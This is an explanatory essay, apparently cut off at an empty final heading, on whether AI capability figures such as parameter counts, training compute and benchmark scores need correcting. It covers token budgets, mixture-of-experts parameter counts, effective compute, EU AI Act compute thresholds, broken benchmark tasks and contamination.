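# Do aggregate measures of AI capability need adjusting to show what systems can actually do?

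## What is a capability figure supposed to tell us?

People compare AI systems by a few figures that are easy to quote and plot: the size of the model, the amount of computation used to train it, and its scores on standard tests. Most readers want to know what a system can do in practical use, and the figures can mislead them in either direction. A test score may be too high because the test questions were in the system's training data, or too low because the system ran out of time or lacked a tool that any real user would have given it. Researchers have therefore proposed corrections, weightings and combined indices, much as military analysts have long turned counts of soldiers and tanks into force scores, which are weighted totals meant to express fighting value.

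### The basic terms

A language model is a mathematical function, and its *parameters are* the numbers that training changes. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) puts contemporary large models at hundreds of billions of parameters. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Parameter count and training compute are both raw, unadjusted figures.

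A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, the model carries out jobs at a computer's command line, and a program tests the result and records a pass or a fail. The model works through a *harness*, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and controls how often it may retry. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues on the separate parts of a harness. Long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 percentage points, tools by 3.3 and middleware (the connecting code) by 2.2, while the system prompt on its own lowered it by 2.3. Weak models also tend to gain more from a harness than strong ones, as *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found over 72 runs in which a capable model built the harness for a weaker one. A change of harness can therefore alter the gap between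 two models as well as raise both their scores.

*Elicitation* is the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance. For example, a tester might rewrite an ambiguous instruction, turn up the model's reasoning setting and run the tasks again. A *composite index* is one number computed from several benchmarks or indicators. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method behind it, which estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on a single scale.

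### Capability under stated conditions

*Effective capability* is what a system achieves on stated tasks, under stated conditions of tools, budget, required reliability and human help. It has a separate value for each combination of tasks and conditions, so it is undefined until both are specified.

Philosophers have offered a tidier account, taken up in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), on which a system has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The paper also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it), which is useful because testers only ever see performance. But applying this account requires specifying what success rate counts as "reliably" and what the system has available when it "tries".

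*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) expresses the expected quality of a result, Q, as a function Q = g(b, s; I), where b is the budgets (training computation, computation during the task, tool calls and so on), s is the mechanisms for spending them, and I is the information available to the system. Each choice of tasks, scoring rule and test protocol has its own g, which the paper calls the capability surface. A benchmark score is the height of that surface at one point. Some points can't be reached in practice. A hardware memory limit can rule out a large model, however good it is, and a deadline can rule out a long search.

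The token budget alone can change a result substantially. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 80%. At the current frontier, the estimate rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the limit per task goes from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The higher figure deserves some caution because AISI has elsewhere put the longest task in its suite at 12 hours, so any longer estimate is extrapolated from the fitted curve. A larger budget also doesn't always help, since on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

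A score also depends on how much help the model gets during the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran their main tests in two conditions for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the research behind part of AISI's account. In one, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right, and could keep trying until it was. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. The feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. A programmer with a good suite of automatic tests works in conditions similar to the first. Someone asking for legal advice has no such check, so a score from the first condition would overstate how well the system can advise them.

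### Three operations called adjustment

Adjusting a capability measure can mean correcting an error in it, combining several measurements into one, or using a test result to estimate performance under other conditions of use.

Suppose two models, Kestrel and Plover, attempt 100 coding tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens each. Kestrel passes 72 and Plover 63. An inspector then finds that ten of the tasks have checking programs that reject every correct solution. Neither model could have passed those ten, so the inspector corrects the scores by removing them, which gives 72 out of 90 and 63 out of 90, or 80% and 70%.

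Next, somebody wants one figure that also covers mathematics. On 100 mathematics problems, Kestrel scores 60% and Plover 64%. A combination of the two subjects, here a plain average, gives Kestrel 70% and Plover 67%.

Then a firm considers buying one of the models, but it can afford only 1 million tokens per task. The test log records how many tokens each model had used when it solved each task. Kestrel is slower. Within the first million tokens, it had solved 36 of the 90 coding tasks and 30 of the mathematics problems, while Plover had solved 54 and 52. Converting the averages to the firm's budget gives 35% for Kestrel and 56% for Plover, so Plover now ranks higher.

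| Figure | Kestrel | Plover |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coding score | 72 | 63 |
| Coding score, faulty tasks removed | 80 | 70 |
| Average of coding and mathematics | 70 | 67 |
| Same average at a tenth of the budget | 35 | 56 |

The correction depends on whether the checking programs were broken, which anyone can verify. Combining the scores requires choosing weights. If mathematics gets three times the weight of coding, Plover leads by 65.5 to 65. Further inspection of the models won't settle which weights are right, because that depends on what the reader wants the figure for. Kestrel's lead in the plain average is uncertain anyway, because with about a hundred tasks per subject, luck in the selection of tasks gives each average a typical error of around three points. NIST, the US standards agency, has tested statistical models for estimating this kind of uncertainty on 22 AI models and three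 benchmarks, and in many cases they gave more precise estimates than current techniques do.

Converting a figure to new conditions requires evidence about those conditions. Here that evidence comes from the log, and AISI's horizons at different budgets rely on the same sort of cut-off. But a model told it has a million tokens might work differently from one told it has ten million, so the converted figures are estimates until somebody runs the test at the smaller budget. Other conversions depend more on assumptions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated how long a task models can complete when their cost is capped at a fraction of a human's, from a quarter down to a thirty-second. It fitted one curve for the chance that a model passes a task of a given length and another for the chance that a passing run costs no more than the cap.

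### What kind of number is it?

Plover's 56 is 1.6 times Kestrel's 35, but this doesn't show that Plover is 1.6 times as capable. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the standard account of why. On an ordinal scale only the order counts, as with the hardness of minerals. On an interval scale equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention, so a day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense, as it does for length or a count of eggs. Perrier sorts AI measures the same way: a place on a leaderboard is ordinal, a parameter count is on a ratio scale, and a capability score from item response theory (a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together) is, at least hypothetically, on an interval scale. Parameters and solved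 tasks have a true zero as counts, but may not have one as measures of capability, so their ratios don't carry over to capability without further argument. Even the interval status of item-response scores is disputed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that some researchers regard any order-preserving stretch of such a scale as equally valid. The typology itself is also disputed. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that designers of statistical software adopted it without answering the old criticisms, and Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data, though "illegal" under his rules, often leads to fruitful results.

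### Who uses the figures

Buyers are the largest group of users. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the readers of evaluation reports. They need a figure for their own tasks and budget, so the reported figure usually has to be converted. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network that includes the United States, Japan and the European Union, gives the example of software that screens job applicants. One employer may care most about not missing a strong candidate and another about filtering out unqualified ones, so a model that suits the first can fail the second. A single average also hides differences between tasks. *BEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of AI tools that build simulation models, found that no language model led on every task, and recommends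 reporting results separately for each. Buyers also need to know whether the test covered the model alone or the whole system they would use. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) matches models to jobs, but its profiles describe models in isolation, while many firms deploy them with outside memory and tools that make up for some of their weaknesses.

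Regulators need a figure that a second laboratory can reproduce, from a test that developers cannot prepare for. According to NAAIMES, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that evaluations should demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. In the United States, NIST has started a programme that withholds test data from models until they are evaluated, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports.

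Forecasters care less about the level of a figure than about its consistency over time, so that a step this year means the same as a step two years ago. Policymakers who follow the forecasts may look at only one such series. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip suggests that busy policymakers should choose the time-horizon chart from the evaluation group METR. Test conditions can change the trend in this kind of chart. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend in its own time horizons on cyber tasks was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million.

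Developers' safety policies tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, so for them underestimating a system is worse than overestimating it. They need an estimate close to the most the system could do for a skilled user. AISI points out that a score is only a lower bound if performance is still rising when the budget runs out. NAAIMES distinguishes average accuracy, which suits questions about typical use, from worst-case statistics, which suit risk assessment. Plover's 56 at a small budget may be exactly what the purchasing firm needs, but a safety team would learn more from Kestrel's 70 at the large one and would probably ask for a still larger budget.

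### The case for leaving figures raw

There is a respectable case against adjusting every figure to suit such different needs. Anyone can count the parameters of a model whose files are public, and anyone with the test log can recount the passes. Adjustment adds choices about which tasks to remove, how to weight the rest and what budget to assume, and people with an interest in the result can use each choice to influence it. Plover's seller would argue for a heavy weight on mathematics, Kestrel's for a generous budget, and both could defend their number in public. Careful testers also make mistakes. NAAIMES lists refining prompts on the same questions that supply the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends refining on 70–80% of the questions and reporting results only on the 20–30% that nobody looked at while tuning.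 A tester who runs the default settings once and publishes the count has fewer chances to make that mistake.

The argument is strongest for parameter counts and training compute. A benchmark score already depends on the tester's choices of harness, token limit and number of attempts, so a reader who doesn't adjust it accepts those choices. McFadyen and colleagues warn that most of their scores are not directly comparable with published ones, because they used larger budgets and at most 100 tasks per benchmark. It is sensible to keep the raw passes and test conditions on record beside any adjusted figure, so that a sceptic can undo the adjustment. Tests of predictive validity, which check a measure against results that weren't used to build it, can then show whether the extra choices made in adjusting the score were worthwhile.

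## How much do parameter counts and training compute say about what a model can do?

Parameter counts and training compute are the easiest figures to use without adjustment, because nobody has to run a test to get them. Parameter count has lost most of its value as a guide to what a model can do. Training compute has kept more of its value, since it can still be used to distinguish a very large project from a small one. But two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ widely in capability if their developers trained them in different years or by different methods.

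### Why size was once a good guide

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) showed that a language model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) fell smoothly as the model grew, provided that data and compute kept pace. For about two years, parameter count also gave a fair ranking of models, because developers trained them on similar amounts of text. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the larger models also used more training compute.

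The rule of six operations per parameter per token is C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass through the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameter, takes about four more operations.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind broke the link between size and rank in 2022, with *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the loss:

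L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The 1.69 is loss that no model can avoid, the second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. For Gopher the last two terms are 0.05 and 0.25, so most of its avoidable loss came from too little text. The team then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its two terms are 0.08 and 0.16, for a total loss of 1.94 against Gopher's 1.99. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%, though Gopher was four times the size. Besiroglu and colleagues later found errors in the fitted constants, but their own fit still supported training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

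Gupta and Reddie (2026) recount in *The LLM Mirage* that the Chinchilla result strengthened the belief that compute budgets decide who can reach the frontier. Developers soon trained models on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run for millions of users. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, that took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, more than Gopher used, even though Gopher is 35 times larger.

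### Counting a mixture-of-experts model

Even the number of parameters is now ambiguous, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning and code* describes a 128-billion-parameter model from the French developer Mistral that is dense, meaning it uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* describes a model with 119 billion parameters and 128 experts, of which 4 are active per token. That is about 3% of the experts but over 5% of the parameters, because the model uses the parts of the network outside the experts for every token.

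In a larger example, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* listed 1.05 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active when the model's preview came out on 6 October 2026. The total determines how much memory the model needs, since any expert might be needed for the next token. The active count determines the computation per token, so it is the right N for the rule of six. With 49 billion active parameters, training would take about 34 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. Using the total by mistake would give 1.6 trillion tokens.

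Neither the total nor the active parameter count gives the size of the dense model that would perform equally well. Users of open models often estimate that size with the geometric mean of the two counts, which is the square root of their product. For Large 4 it is √(1,050 × 49), or about 227 billion. This rule of thumb has no derivation, and its inputs are less certain than they look. By November the *Mistral Large 4* (2026) page gave 52 billion active parameters, which raises the estimate to 234 billion. For the previous model, NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* gives 41 billion active parameters, including a 2.5-billion-parameter component for reading images.

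A small comparison shows that none of these counts predicts much. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported the scores of five mixture-of-experts models on its composite index, in a post that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX republished. The counts for gpt-oss come from OpenAI's model card.

| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Geometric mean (billions) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
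| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 41 | 166 | 23 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 | 6.5 | 28 | 27 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 117 | 5.1 | 24 | 33 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 | 12 | 38 | 36 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 122 | 10 | 35 | 42 |

Large 3 is the largest model by every count but has the lowest score, partly because the other four worked through long chains of reasoning before answering and it did not. Parameter counts don't reflect that difference in training and use. Among the four models of about 120 billion parameters, the two with ten billion or more active parameters did better than the two with fewer. This is some support for looking at active parameters, but four models are too few for strong evidence.

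A model can also improve a good deal without gaining parameters. After the preview of Large 4, Mistral gave it three weeks of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks, and kept it at 1.05 trillion parameters. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that its score on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, credits the extra training with higher scores in cyber defence as well.

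### Effective parameters

Researchers have proposed stricter versions of the same idea. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Clark and colleagues at DeepMind define an effective parameter count as the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss. They start from a dense model of size N, give it E experts, and fit the loss L of the result. Slightly simplified, the fit is:

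log L = a log N + b log E + c (log N)(log E) + d

A dense model has E = 1, so log E is zero and two terms vanish. Setting the two losses equal gives the effective count N̄:

log N̄ = log N + (b + c log N)(log E)/a

In their data a and b are negative and c is positive, so the benefit of adding experts shrinks as the model grows. For their best routing method, it would disappear at around 900 billion parameters. But they trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski and colleagues (2024) increased the amount of text with model size and found that the advantage over dense models widened with scale. The reliability of an effective parameter count therefore depends on the experiments used to fit the formula, and a formula fitted to small models trained on a fixed amount of text is a poor guide to a model like Large 4.

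Numerical precision calls for a similar correction. A developer can store each parameter in 16 bits, or in 8 or 4 to save memory, and the parameter count doesn't change. Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, write the effective count of a model trained with P-bit weights as:

N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ))

The constant γ is estimated by fitting the formula to training runs. The formula has further factors of the same form for the other numbers that the network handles. If γ is 2.7, a value chosen here for illustration, a model with 16-bit weights keeps 99.7% of its nominal parameter count, one with 8-bit weights keeps 95%, and one with 4-bit weights keeps 77%. A 70-billion-parameter model trained with 4-bit weights would then count as a 54-billion-parameter model.

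For a model compressed after training, Kumar and colleagues' formula adds to the loss a penalty that grows with the number of training tokens per parameter. Compression therefore does the most damage to a small model trained on a great deal of text. Their largest test model had 1.7 billion parameters, so applying the formula to a frontier model is a long extrapolation. A measurement would help for Large 4. Lautier lists versions of it from about 610 gigabytes, at 4 bits per parameter, down to 233 gigabytes, at 1 bit, and notes that nobody has published a test of what the smaller versions lose.

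*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2024) measures progress by capability density, which is a model's effective parameter count divided by its actual count. The effective count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match the model's benchmark score. Xiao and colleagues estimate it by training a family of reference models and fitting the relation between size and score. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. They found that the highest density among open models doubled about every three and a half months, or increased roughly elevenfold in a year.

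That rate is easy to read too much into. Density rises when developers find a better method, but also when they train a small model on far more text, which takes more compute. Because density is calculated from benchmark scores, anything that inflates the scores inflates density too. The measure is more useful for predicting how good a phone-sized model will be next year than for estimating how much cheaper good models have become to train.

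### Effective compute

The usual adjusted measure of training compute is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency is the number of operations an older reference method needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the number a newer method needs to reach the same level. If a training method from 2026 needs 10²⁴ operations to match a model that took 10²⁵ in 2024, its efficiency is 10, and a developer who uses 10²⁵ operations with the new method has 10²⁶ of effective compute.

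The rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance is not well known. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that this compute had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This is a reduction of nearly 3 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the same rate by comparing compute with capability scores. The comparison isn't circular, because the scores are derived only from benchmark results. Its estimates are higher than the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Other estimates put the rate at about 6 times a year, and Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60.

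Over two years the differences compound.

| Multiplier per year | After two years | Compute then needed to match a 10²⁵ model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 | 36 | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 16 | 256 | 3.9 × 10²² |
| 60 | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 400. In a joint post, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter estimate that pre-training compute grows by a factor of four to five a year, or 16 to 25 over two years. So the uncertainty about the multiplier is much larger than two years' growth in the compute it multiplies.

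The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text. Scher looked at how little compute a later model needs to match an earlier model's benchmark results. Later developers can learn from the earlier model's outputs, so catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier.

A single multiplier may also not exist. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) removed the main innovations of 2012–2023 one at a time from small models. This accounted for only a small part of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had implied. Further experiments suggested that this was because some improvements, above all the switch to the transformer (the network design behind current language models), increase efficiency much more at large scale. Two developers who adopt the same methods can therefore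 have different efficiencies because one has a bigger budget for compute. Effective compute is reasonable as a rough description of a trend, but an estimate for a single model needs a range of at least a few-fold in each direction.

### Computation that the total leaves out

The standard measure of physical compute adds up the operations used in pre-training (learning to predict text) and post-training (everything the developer does afterwards to shape the model), weighting every operation equally. Epoch AI uses this sum for its own estimates, but argues in a joint post that it is becoming a worse guide to capability, because an operation can now add far more capability at one stage than at another.

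OpenAI's o1 is the main example of a model improving substantially with little extra training compute. It received extra training in step-by-step reasoning, probably on top of GPT-4o and probably using less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch judges that using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI hasn't confirmed which model o1 was built on, and o1 also spent longer on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose starting point is better documented, went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during a reinforcement learning run that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model.

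Compute also goes uncounted in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", because most accounts include only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, using 3% of the compute. Developers also use existing models to write training text, which for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pre-training budget, and to grade a new model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Adding this compute would make the total more complete, but not necessarily a better predictor of what a model can do. A teacher trained with 10²⁵ operations can be used to train fifty students, and there is no accounting rule for dividing its compute among them.

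In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) compare improvements by their *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to increase pre-training compute to get the same rise in score. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model family's benchmark score, and access to a calculator adds 7. The calculator's gain is then 10^0.7, or about 5. Most of the techniques they surveyed, which included better prompts, tools and choosing the best of several answers, had gains of more than 5, and some had gains of more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

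Those factors don't transfer reliably between tasks. The calculator might give a factor of 5 on arithmetic and no gain on translation. Two techniques that each give a factor of 5 may also give less than 25 together if they fix the same mistakes. The unit fails where extra pre-training has stopped helping, as Epoch believes it had for GPT-4o on these tests. If no realistic amount of pre-training would produce the gain, the equivalent amount of compute is undefined or absurdly large. The unit works best for comparing techniques on one benchmark with one family of models.

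These totals exclude inference compute, the operations a model performs while it answers. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so a 10,000-token answer from Large 4 takes about 10¹⁵ operations. Using more inference compute can improve a result while training compute stays the same, as AISI's tests at different token budgets showed.

### Compute thresholds in law

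Despite these problems, legislators have written training compute into law. Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That puts it in the class of models with systemic risk, whose developers must carry out extra safety assessments. Meta's largest Llama 3 model exceeds this threshold. The Austrian regulator RTR estimates that the model's training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, and the rule of six gives the same figure for its 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens.

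The European Commission uses a lower compute threshold to help decide which models count as general-purpose. Its July 2025 guidelines set this threshold at 10²³ operations, up from 10²² in the draft, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The model must also be able to generate language, images or video. BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) mentions a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of training data as typical of the threshold. A model of that size would reach 10²³ operations if trained on about 17 trillion tokens.

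The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July, postponed other duties but not the general-purpose rules, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order, now defunct, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California adopted the same threshold in its 2025 frontier AI law, which also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

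Critics say that such thresholds miss capable models. Gupta and Reddie point to small military systems in Ukraine, which have only millions of parameters and run on modest hardware. This is a serious objection to a security policy based on compute, but a weaker one to Article 51, which concerns general-purpose models. Efficiency gains are a bigger problem for the European rule. If training efficiency improves only threefold a year, a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations can match one from two years earlier that was at the 10²⁵ threshold. If it improves 16-fold or more a year, the later model would fall below even the 10²³ threshold.

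The rule for modified models has a similar gap. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the indicative criterion that a company becomes responsible for its modified version of somebody else's model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. By Epoch's estimates, the training that turned GPT-4o into o1 and the training that produced R1-Zero would both have fallen below that threshold.

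A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were developing. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of models looked set to pass it within months, and the Commission had not committed to an update. But Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes the threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted over time and used alongside benchmarks.

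Defenders of compute thresholds answer that the number doesn't have to measure capability precisely. Epoch's joint post, despite its criticisms, points out that developers allocate compute before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and it can be compared across companies. A benchmark score isn't available before training, because there is no model to test yet. The guidelines make use of this early information by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold or is expected to. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes their reasoning that large training runs need planning well ahead.

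On this view, the threshold is a first filter that selects models for closer examination. To correct the filter's errors, the Act lets a developer whose model is above the threshold argue from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). It also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Designation matters more as training methods improve, and it depends on somebody testing models below the threshold.

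## What makes a headline benchmark score too high or too low?

A benchmark score has an advantage over a parameter count or a compute total because it is based on what the model did when tested. But a fault in the questions, the harness or the marking rules can shift the score by more than the gap between leading models.

### Faulty tasks

A faulty task usually makes a score too low, because the checking program or answer key rejects correct work. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects, is a well-documented case. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and passes if its change satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers had filtered 1,699 candidate problems. It withdrew its support eighteen months later in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

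The company had re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.

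That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the set. If the rest are sound, a model working only from the descriptions would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and this lower ceiling may explain some of the apparent slowdown in coding progress.

OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so it had little chance of finding tests that accept wrong answers. It looked for both kinds of fault in SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as the replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working from AI agents' reviews judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% were broken and retracted its recommendation.

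The best models passed 80.3% of those tasks, or 587. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were. Some of the broken tasks had weak tests that accepted incomplete fixes, but the agents gave this as the main fault in only about 30 tasks, and the engineers in 69. Models must therefore also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or misleading descriptions. They may have guessed the missing details or already known the answer.

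Tests written by experts have errors too. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems, mostly unpublished, that typically take a specialist hours to solve. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time, about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI later posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The first reviewers probably missed so many because checking such a problem can take nearly as long as solving it. The revised version came out in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. Scores from the two versions therefore shouldn't be plotted on the same trend line.

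Auditors can now use models to search for errors cheaply. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes work by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran twelve models on 5,406 questions from the MMLU exam set. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong every time. But the method missed 51 of the 85 errors that an earlier expert review had found. Other automatic signals can miss a larger share. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), such signals caught between two and four of nine expert-confirmed flaws, though nine is a very small sample.

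Different models also make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on questions about images. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, against 26–27% by chance. Agreement among models is therefore a reason for an expert to look at a question. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that twelve models all missed, including one that refers to a missing figure. It recommends reviewing them but does not call them errors. Deleting such questions without a review would raise every model's score, because no model got them right.

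### Contamination

A contaminated score overstates how well a model will do on new tasks, because the model has seen the questions or answers in training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers thought almost impossible. One requires an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or official fixes word for word.

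Such recall proves exposure, but it doesn't show how many points to subtract from a score. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 comparison by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two older coding benchmarks. Models did better on the tasks most similar to their training data than on the least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. These gaps probably overstate the effect of contamination, since tasks that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier.

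The usual remedy for contamination is to keep the questions private. On 28 October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a new version of its composite index, with 60% of the weight on private questions or hidden answers, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had entered the old version in fourth place days earlier, lost that position. Its distance from the leader grew from 3 points to 12. IT之家 interprets this as the removal of score inflation, but the new version also has harder tasks and gives more weight to long tasks that use tools. To isolate the effect of contamination, testers would have to compare scores on public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty.

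Some developers may also have access to a private benchmark. Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. For public benchmarks, developers can screen for memorised questions and report a second score without them. Anthropic uses such screens, and reports in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 results that they flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Another approach is to train every model on the task before testing, so that earlier exposure matters less.

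### Harness and settings

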